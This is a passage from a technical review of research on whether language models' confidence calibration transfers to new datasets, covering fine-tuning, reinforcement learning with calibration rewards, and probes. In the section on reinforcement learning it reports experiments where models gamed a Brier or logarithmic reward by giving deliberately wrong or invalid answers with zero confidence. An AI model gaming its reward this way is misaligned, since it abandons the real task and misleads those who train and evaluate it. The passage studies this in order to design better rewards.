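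Accuracy was low partly because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions to which the model gave ten identical answers. Most questions were of this kind, and the researchers wanted to balance the levels of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, the removal reduced the accuracy of the most common answer from 0.54 on the full dataset to 0.31 on the test questions. The untuned model's average confidence was about 0.9, so its ECE on the full dataset would probably have been nearer 0.4 than 0.61.

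The harder test used three datasets that played no part in training. TruthfulQA asks the model to choose between a true statement and a common misconception, MetaMedQA has medical questions with six options, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. These are the results after tuning on all three sources together:

| Model | New dataset | Accuracy before | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
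|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MetaMedQA | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MetaMedQA | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | LegalBench | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

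AUROC rose in all six cases. Since accuracy changed little, the gains probably reflect better confidence rather than better answers. ECE fell on the medical and legal questions but rose on TruthfulQA for both models.

### Why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA

Steyvers and colleagues do not explain the rise on TruthfulQA, but their figures suggest a cause. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For the untuned GPT-4.1-mini, this sum is between 0.90 and 0.92 on five of the six datasets, and 0.96 on GSM8K. The model was about equally confident on every dataset, so its ECE depended almost entirely on how often it was right. It was right 81% of the time on TruthfulQA, so a confidence of 0.91 happened to be close to its accuracy.

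The model was right on only about 30% of the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning taught it to lower its confidence. This helps on datasets where its confidence is far too high, but a large reduction makes it underconfident where its confidence was only 0.1 too high. AUROC can still rise because it doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

The number of answer options in the training data could add to this effect, since guesses are right far more often with TruthfulQA's two options than with MMLU-Pro's ten. The link between agreement and accuracy could also add to it, because that link varied widely between datasets. When agreement was used directly as confidence on the full datasets, its ECE was 0.29 on MMLU-Pro, 0.27 on GSM8K and 0.08 on TriviaQA. A correction learned mostly from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K would be too severe for a dataset that resembles TriviaQA.

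However, the tuned model did more than learn the training set's average accuracy. A constant confidence of 0.3 would have an ECE of about 0.48 on TruthfulQA, 0.38 on MetaMedQA and 0.32 on LegalBench. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE after tuning was much lower, at 0.18 to 0.20, so it must have given higher confidence on these easier datasets than on the ones it was trained on, though its confidence on TruthfulQA was apparently still too low.

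### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also tested confidence without numbers by showing a model two questions and asking which one it was more likely to answer correctly. In each training pair, they marked the question with greater agreement between sampled answers as the right choice.

Training GPT-4.1-mini only on comparisons did not improve its numerical confidences on the three new datasets. Average ECE did not change, and AUROC fell by 0.02. Training it only on numerical confidence did not improve its comparisons either. Llama showed broadly the same pattern. If the models derived both responses from the same internal estimate, training on one task should have improved the other.

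Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. The models may instead have a common estimate that fine-tuning only teaches them to express in the format they practised. Either way, a gain on one confidence task is weak evidence of a general ability.

Training on comparisons as well as numerical confidence gave better numerical confidences than training on numerical confidence alone. For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA, from 0.18 to 0.15 on MetaMedQA and from 0.20 to 0.15 on LegalBench, while AUROC rose by 0.03 or 0.04 on each. Llama's ECE fell to 0.05 on MetaMedQA and 0.03 on LegalBench. On TruthfulQA, Llama's ECE stayed at 0.18 and its AUROC fell to 0.63, below the untuned model's 0.66. After joint training, Llama was also slightly worse at comparisons than after training on comparisons alone.

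The overall gain may come from the variety of tasks, but the joint models also trained on more examples. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with the same number of examples in each condition.

### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the kind of task limits transfer. According to its abstract, tasks fall into two families, reasoning and retrieval, where retrieval means finding or copying information. Training on confidence in one reasoning task carried over to other reasoning tasks, often improving calibration without reducing accuracy. It also led models to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence and to check their own work. Confidence training also transferred between retrieval tasks, but training across the two families worsened both calibration and accuracy.

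The proposed explanation is that a single confidence number has to express both doubt about whether the model found the right passage and doubt about whether its reasoning is sound. Suppose a model reads a contract and calculates a fee. It could use the wrong clause, or use the right one and make an arithmetic error. A model trained only on retrieval could learn to be confident whenever it finds a matching passage, even if its arithmetic is wrong. The paper reports that separating these two uncertainties restores transfer between the families, using fine-tuning alone.

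The results from Steyvers and colleagues only partly fit this account. Tuning on trivia reduced mathematical accuracy, which resembles the harm across families, but TriviaQA tested recall in that experiment because the model had no passage to search. GPT-4.1-mini also learned from multiple-choice, mathematics and trivia questions together with little sign of interference. Mixing different tasks may therefore avoid some of the harm that comes from training on one and testing on another, even without splitting confidence in two.

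### Fine-tuning for other purposes

Developers more often fine-tune a model to improve its answers than to improve its confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined how such fine-tuning affects confidence measures based on token probabilities or on agreement between outputs. It tested 216 combinations of six models, 12 measures and three datasets, which covered translation, reading comprehension and mathematics.

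The paper scores confidence by discarding the least confident outputs and tracking the average quality of the rest. A score of 1 means that this works as well as discarding the worst outputs first, and 0 means that it works no better than discarding outputs at random. The score measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration, the paper's term for it. After fine-tuning, the score fell in 112 configurations and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 decreases and 47 increases were statistically significant.

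The nearly even split may be partly an artefact. One of the 12 measures is entropy, which is high when a model is unsure, so its sign has to be reversed before it can serve as confidence. For all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the reported changes for entropy and average token probability were opposite in direction and almost equal in size. For BART on reading comprehension, for example, the score rose by 0.626 with token probability and fell by 0.638 with entropy. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, the two measures' AUROCs added up to about 1 for every model, as they would if one ranking were the reverse of the other. If the paper did not reverse the sign of entropy and similar measures, many improvements were counted as declines and vice versa.

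Average token probability does not have this problem. After fine-tuning, it ranked outputs better in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were on GSM8K. Fine-tuning can therefore help or harm this measure, but the figure of 112 is not a reliable estimate of how often it does harm.

Continued training can also harm a model's confidence estimates, because it tends to raise the token probability of outputs whether or not they improve. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that 51% of Llama-3.1-8B's test answers on reading comprehension became more probable but worse between the first round of training and the last. The paper suggests that token probability partly reflects how closely an output resembles the training data, and it found small correlations between them on two datasets. A developer who calibrates a model and later fine-tunes it for another purpose should therefore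 check its confidence again.

### Varied data or better targets?

Varied training data may be one reason transfer succeeds. The clearest evidence comes from the comparison task, in which the model must choose the question whose sampled answers agree more. When Steyvers and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons from one dataset, its success rate on the other two rose by less than one percentage point on average. When they tuned it on all three, its success rate on the new datasets rose by about seven points. For Llama, the corresponding gains were less than one point and about 13 points.

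With numerical confidence, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.05 on unfamiliar datasets whether it had trained on one source or three. Llama's average gain was 0.04 with one source and 0.07 with three, and most of the difference came from MetaMedQA. The two conditions also used different test datasets, and training on three sources used more examples. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 examples are nearly enough, which makes it less likely that quantity alone explains good transfer, but their results do not show how well 1,000 examples from a single dataset would work.

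Better training targets improve calibration on the source datasets. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report agreement, its ECE was 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, 0.37 on GSM8K and 0.23 on TriviaQA. When they converted agreement to observed accuracy before training, ECE fell to 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08. AUROC hardly changed, so the model's ability to rank answers came from learning to predict agreement. The low ECE came from the conversion, which was fitted to the source datasets. Steyvers and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the new datasets, where the conversion could make calibration worse.

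Graded confidence targets may also be more informative than right-or-wrong labels. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained models on graded confidences at intermediate points in their reasoning, which made the reasoning more efficient. Training on right-or-wrong labels instead gave weaker and less consistent gains. Shuffling the graded confidences among the examples largely removed or reversed the gains, so each confidence had to match its example. However, these gains were in efficiency rather than calibration, and Kapoor and colleagues obtained good transfer with right-or-wrong labels.

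Existing experiments support varied data somewhat better than any particular kind of target as the reason ranking transfers. Neither explanation shows why calibration should hold when accuracy changes, and the TruthfulQA results show that it may not.

Another weakness of training on written targets is that the standard loss rewards a model for reproducing the target text, so it treats "0.70" in place of "0.71" as an error, much as it would "0.10". Lin and colleagues chose this training because it was easier, though they considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled. Some later methods use fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning.

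## Does reinforcement learning with a calibration reward transfer to new datasets?

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training question several times, and each response receives a numerical reward. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. When the responses include a confidence, a proper scoring rule can determine the reward. A small error in the confidence then lowers the reward much less than a large one.

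Developers usually train reasoning models with a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and the stated confidence does not affect the reward, so nothing in the training discourages overconfidence.

### When wrong answers pay

The obvious calibration reward is the negative Brier score, $-(q-z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets −0.21 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.7.

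Damani and colleagues showed that a model can learn this exploit. They started with a model that RLVR had trained to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After further training on the Brier reward alone, the model began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero on every dataset, while its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible value. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure harms the goal.

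Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a correct answer:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals $p$, which leaves $p^2$. The honest 70% answer now earns 0.49, and the deliberate mistake still earns 0. Among honestly rated answers, the one most likely to be right earns the most.

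One point is the smallest bonus that guarantees this, but it only weakly rewards improvement on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under RLVR. This did little harm to accuracy on HotpotQA, where RLCR reached 62.1% and RLVR 63.0%.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but the same bonus does not make it safe. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

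$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This expected reward is 0 at $p = 0$, falls to −0.31 at about $p = 0.27$, and becomes positive again only above about 0.65. If a model's best answer has a probability of being correct between 0 and about 0.65, the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0. A larger bonus shrinks this range but never removes it, because close to $p = 0$ the penalty for uncertainty grows faster with $p$ than the expected bonus does.

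Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next draw. It could also output an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. When the reward used the logarithmic score, the model chose −1 almost every time, and its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse in this way. Its accuracy was 59.5%, and its calibration was only slightly worse than with the Brier score. The toy task's prompt mentioned the invalid answer, which probably made the exploit easier to find.

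### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both, so low confidence was often appropriate. For each question, the model generated its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score.

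"Beyond Binary Rewards" compares RLCR with three ways of adding confidence estimates to the RLVR model. Two use a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier that reads the question and the response and predicts whether the answer is right, one trained with the logarithmic score and the other with the Brier score. The third is a linear probe on the RLVR model's final layer. The test data are 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each given with both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, and six other datasets.

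| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six others | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, logarithmic classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Compared with the base model, RLCR roughly halved calibration error on datasets it had not trained on and improved discrimination there, while RLVR made calibration worse. But RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on those datasets as on HotpotQA, where it was 0.03. A developer who saw only the HotpotQA result would expect far better calibration than users would get on other datasets.

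The absolute rise of 0.18 in ECE is more informative than the factor of seven, which overstates the loss somewhat because an ECE of 0.03 is about as low as this test can measure. With 1,000 questions in ten evenly filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.04 by chance.

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on the other datasets. Of the three models compared, Qwen3-8B had the highest ECE on HotpotQA, 0.23, and the lowest on the other datasets, 0.17. This is too small a sample to establish a trend, but it suggests that a model's calibration error on the source dataset, HotpotQA, is a poor guide to its error on other datasets.

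Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on the six datasets only from 0.46 to 0.39. Removing the analysis from RLCR raised its ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. Damani and colleagues suggest two further reasons why RLCR transferred better than the classifiers: its confidence had to keep adapting as the model's accuracy improved during training, and it could use the same internal representations that produced the answer. They did not test either explanation separately.

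### Where the remaining error comes from

The results for individual datasets show a clear pattern. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
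| TriviaQA | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.62. Its ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy was almost the same, and generally grew as accuracy rose or fell from that level. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 0.12, and about 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 0.91. Its confidence therefore fell on harder questions, but by much less than its accuracy did.

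On CommonsenseQA, RLCR had a higher ECE than RLVR, and the untrained base model had a reported ECE of 0.00. Damani and colleagues attribute RLVR's low error to coincidence. The RLVR model stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on nearly every question in every dataset, and it answered about 90% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that fine-tuning worsened calibration on TruthfulQA for models that had been overconfident on other datasets.

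A constant confidence is a stricter baseline than the base model. Stating 0.62, the accuracy on HotpotQA, for every answer would give an average ECE of 0.24 on the six datasets, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Lowering confidence would therefore have been enough to produce most of the fall in ECE from the base model's 0.40, but it cannot explain the gain in AUROC by itself. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, would be 0.25 for the constant and was 0.21 for RLCR. A constant matched to the accuracy on each dataset would score better, at 0.17, and RLCR beat it only on TriviaQA.

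Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in those that contradicted one another. Since at most one of them can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. With the calibration reward, the sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on other datasets, though not as far above as with RLVR.

### Training on mathematics instead

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested it on three mathematics datasets and five others, including HotpotQA. In one variant, SFT+RLCR, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

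| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, five others | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39 | 0.45 | 56.1% | 47.8% |
| RLVR | 0.26 | 0.49 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, logarithmic classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 0.10 | 0.27 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLVR, probe | 0.13 | 0.30 | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 72.7% | 50.9% |
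| SFT+RLCR | 0.08 | 0.18 | 72.2% | 43.8% |

RLCR's advantage was smaller here. It was no better than the classifiers on mathematics and only slightly better than the Brier classifier on the other datasets. SFT+RLCR had the lowest error in both columns, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell below that of the untrained model.

Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because it had been trained on numerical answers. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy on the five datasets to 49.8%, but worsened ECE from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. The original confidence scores may therefore have been good partly because of the bug, since an unrelated number is easy to recognise as a wrong answer to a trivia question.

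### Why training can leave confidence high

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits calibration, because reasoning models rarely state low confidence before training starts. They call this initial distribution of confidences the confidence prior.

The argument treats stating a confidence as a choice among a fixed set of values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all values. Each value has a logit $\eta_i$, which training raises or lowers in proportion to

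$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Because of the factor $\pi_i$, training barely changes the probability of a value the model almost never states, even if that value would earn a much higher reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. The expected Brier reward is −0.63 for stating 0.95 and −0.21 for stating 0.30, so the model would do better to state 0.30. But the gradient for 0.30 is only 0.004. The gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large, if the model stated the two values equally often.

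Sampling adds to the difficulty. With eight responses per question, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a low confidence value that has a 1% chance of appearing in each response appears at least once for only about 8% of questions. For the rest, training has no low value to compare with the high ones.

To test this in practice, they trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, using RLCR and two other calibration rewards. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC ended lower than it began for all three rewards. The eight responses to each question contained about five different confidence values or fewer. The models seem to have lowered their average confidence without learning which answers were less likely to be correct.

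After training with RLCR, accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

The gradient argument explains why learning is slow, but it does not show that a model can never move away from its prior. Damani and colleagues found that after RLCR their Qwen2.5-7B model used the whole range of confidences on HotpotQA, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. They sampled 32 responses per question, so a confidence value with a 1% chance of being sampled would appear at least once for 28% of questions. They also started from a base model, whose confidences may have been less concentrated. With Qwen3-8B, the model that Wang and colleagues used, RLCR left a much larger error on HotpotQA, as we would expect from the gradient argument.

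The training curves also look worse than the test results. On the mathematics test sets, RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, and four of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested scored higher than the untrained model. The training curves may look worse because most of these methods kept only training questions with both right and wrong responses, and confidence is hardest to get right on those.

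### Five methods and a proposed remedy

Wang and colleagues compared five methods that add a calibration reward to reinforcement learning:

- RLCR scores each confidence against whether that answer was right.
- DCPO scores it against a mixture of that answer's correctness and the share of all responses to the question that were right. It applies the accuracy reward only to the words of the answer and the calibration reward only to the confidence.
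- Rewarding Doubt first trains the model for accuracy and then trains only the confidence. It uses a logarithmic score with a cap, and since the answers no longer change, deliberate mistakes cannot raise the reward.
- CoCA, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Confidence Before Answering*, has the model state its confidence before it answers.
- C3RL uses whole numbers from 0 to 9 and a reward that depends on whether all, some or none of the responses to a question were right.

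Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning so that it starts with a wider range of confidences. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.15. The average target is still 0.30, and the targets for right and wrong responses to the same question are always 0.5 apart.

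Most questions were very easy or very hard for the model, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the same number of examples for each target value. The model learned confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not imitate its own mistakes.

They tested on eight mathematics datasets, which they call in-distribution, and on eight general ones. Only one of the mathematics datasets came from the same source as the training questions, so the table shows it separately. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is without CalibSFT and the second is with it.

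| Method | ECE, held-out DeepScaleR | ECE, seven other mathematics sets | ECE, eight general sets | AUROC, eight general sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLVR | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.09 | 0.31, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.10, 0.07 | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.70, 0.74 |
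| CoCA | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| C3RL | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.14 | 0.48, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.63 |

Without CalibSFT, every method had higher error on other mathematics questions than on the held-out source questions, and higher error still on general questions. RLCR's error tripled on a new dataset even within the same subject.

CalibSFT made little difference on the source questions for four of the five methods, but it lowered the error on the general datasets for all five. A researcher who tested only on DeepScaleR would have seen little reason to add it to RLCR or DCPO. The results held up when Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds. They found a similar improvement for RLCR with another model, Gemma4-E2B, whose average ECE over six datasets fell from 0.23 to 0.12. The comparison favours CalibSFT in one respect, because CalibSFT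 gives the model an extra stage of training.

Fine-tuning with CalibSFT, without reinforcement learning, lowered ECE on the general datasets from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above the untrained model's for every method except C3RL.

The gains again look smaller when compared with a constant confidence. The RLCR model without CalibSFT was right on 71% of the held-out source questions. A constant confidence of 0.71 would have an average ECE of 0.30 on the general datasets, about the same as that model's 0.31. RLCR with CalibSFT clearly improves on this, but it does no better than a constant of 0.5, which would have an ECE of 0.18. Several of these datasets are hard and others fairly easy, so a middling confidence is never very far off. The methods with CalibSFT have Brier scores of 0.22 to 0.24 there, which is better than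 the 0.25 of a constant 0.5 but worse than the roughly 0.21 of a constant matched to each dataset's accuracy.

### Does confidence follow accuracy from one dataset to another?

A model whose confidence transfers should be more confident on datasets where it is more often right. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating average confidence with accuracy across datasets. For RLCR, CalibSFT raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.96 on the mathematics datasets and from 0.51 to 0.73 on the general ones. The correlation also rose for the other four methods.

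This is more direct evidence of transfer than an average ECE, because a constant confidence cannot produce it. But each correlation is based on only eight datasets, and it can be high even if confidence changes much less than accuracy. For example, if average confidence rose linearly from 0.60 to 0.65 as accuracy rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the correlation would be perfect even though the model was poorly calibrated.

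The improvement was also uneven. CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, with the largest gains on hard datasets where the models had been very overconfident. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset on which DCPO answered 83% of questions correctly, CalibSFT raised DCPO's ECE from 0.02 to 0.14, though it also raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76. Wang and colleagues attribute DCPO's low initial ECE to confidences that clustered near its accuracy on the dataset. Damani and colleagues explained RLVR's result on CommonsenseQA the same way.

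### Confidence before the answer

A confidence stated before the answer cannot depend on that answer, so it estimates how likely the model is to solve the question. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to send the question to a stronger model. In CoCA, stating the confidence takes about ten tokens, which Li and colleagues report is over 92% fewer than methods that wait for an answer use.

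They train this confidence to match the share of correct answers among the model's current responses to the question. This target changes as the model improves, so it doesn't go out of date as fixed labels would. As in DCPO, the calibration reward applies only to the confidence and the accuracy reward only to the answer, which removes the model's incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

After Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained only on mathematics, its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for Llama3-8B and for a model trained on programming problems.

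The factual result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that simply learned to state low confidences would look well calibrated on questions it usually gets wrong. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.66 can be right on at most 34% of questions, and Yang and colleagues found that SimpleQA is especially hard for small models. If accuracy is near 5%, a model that states a confidence of 0.15 on every question has an ECE of only 0.10.

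The comparison by Wang and colleagues covers a wider range of difficulty, although it uses Qwen3-8B. CoCA had an ECE of 0.21 on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, and 0.40 on PopQA, a set of factual questions where it was right 21% of the time. If the model was underconfident throughout GSM8K and overconfident throughout PopQA, its average confidence fell only from about 0.74 to 0.61.

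*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The target for the first confidence is the share of the model's responses to the question that are correct, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is correct. The paper argues that other methods can train a confidence towards the wrong target.

Of the two possible mismatches, training the late confidence on the success rate is more harmful. Training the early confidence on single answers is noisy, but single results average to the question's success rate, so that is still the best value to state. Training the late confidence on the success rate discards information about which answers are correct. If three in ten responses to a question are right, all ten get a target of 0.3, so training doesn't teach the model to state a higher confidence for the three correct ones.

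*CALIBER* compared methods using the same starting model, training algorithm and number of responses per question. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the two-confidence method had a 52.5% lower ECE on the source dataset than the best single-confidence method. It also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on two of the three new datasets, GPQA and TriviaQA, and was competitive but not the best on the third, SimpleQA. Matching each confidence to its own target reduced calibration error on all three new datasets, and the paper reports that this helped most when the dataset changed. On SimpleQA, a low ECE is again weak evidence without an AUROC.

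## Do probes and separate confidence models transfer to new datasets?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model to change the confidence it states. A probe only reads the model's activations, so it cannot make the answers worse, and it takes almost no compute to run. But a probe is also trained on labelled answers, so it depends on its source dataset as much as the other methods do.

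### How a probe can learn the dataset

To train a linear probe, researchers have the model answer questions, grade the answers, and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the answer. Let $h$ be this list of numbers, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's confidence is

$$c(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ that give the best logarithmic score on the graded answers, with a penalty for large weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an answer lies along it, the higher its confidence.

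This procedure finds a direction that predicts the labels, whether or not that direction represents correctness. Activations also encode a question's topic, length and format, and training will use these if they predict the labels. A probe that detected only the topic could do well on its source dataset and then fail on questions about a single topic, as the rule that set confidence by topic did. With thousands of activations and often only a few thousand labelled answers, many directions fit the source dataset about equally well, and the source labels are not enough to tell which of them will work on other datasets.

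In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues added an output to a language model and trained that output to predict, from the question alone, how likely the model was to answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia questions, the predictions still helped to partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones on other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, but they were poorly calibrated there. Studies of probes therefore also need to measure ranking and calibration separately, but most later ones report only ranking.

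### Probes that failed on new datasets

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six, using three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini). Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). AUROC dropped sharply for most other pairs, and the probes for biology and mathematics worked poorly outside their own subjects.

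In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the answers clustered by dataset, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. Such plots distort distances, but this one suggests that a probe might fail because activations differ more between datasets than between right and wrong answers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found even worse transfer from TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions. They gave models a correct or an incorrect answer to each question, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Both answers are to the same question, so the probe cannot rely on the topic. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97 for 11 models. When they tested the probes for eight of these models on three other datasets, each model's average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66.

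On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance. Reversing the output of the worst probe would raise its AUROC to 0.82. A probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about correctness on HaluEval, but in a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA.

The refitted probe's 0.99 on HaluEval may overstate how much information the model holds about whether an answer is true. A language model wrote HaluEval's false answers, so the probe could partly be detecting their style. Cho and colleagues checked that their TruthfulQA probes still worked on reworded answers, but that check did not cover HaluEval.

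A confidence measure that isn't trained on a dataset avoids this problem. For Qwen2-7B, P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is correct, had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the same three datasets where the transferred probe averaged 0.66. On TruthfulQA, the probe's training dataset, P(True) was no better than chance at 0.48, because the model rates many of the dataset's misconceptions as correct. The probe is therefore most useful on the kind of question it was trained on, and an untrained measure can be the better choice elsewhere.

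### Probes that worked on new datasets

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had more success within mathematics in *Knowing When to Quit*. Their probe is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. After each token of a model's reasoning, it estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the model stops if the estimate is too low. They trained it on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested it on competition problems (OlympiadBench), and also did the reverse.

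The two datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Phi-3-mini solved 87% of GSM8K but only 16% of OlympiadBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% and 43%. Each probe was scored by the accuracy of the remaining answers after the model gave up on a given share of questions. The probe trained on GSM8K still did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, and the gap was only slightly larger when the datasets were swapped. When Phi-3-mini gave up on 90% of OlympiadBench questions, accuracy on the rest rose to 64% with the probe trained there, compared with 34% for the best alternative.

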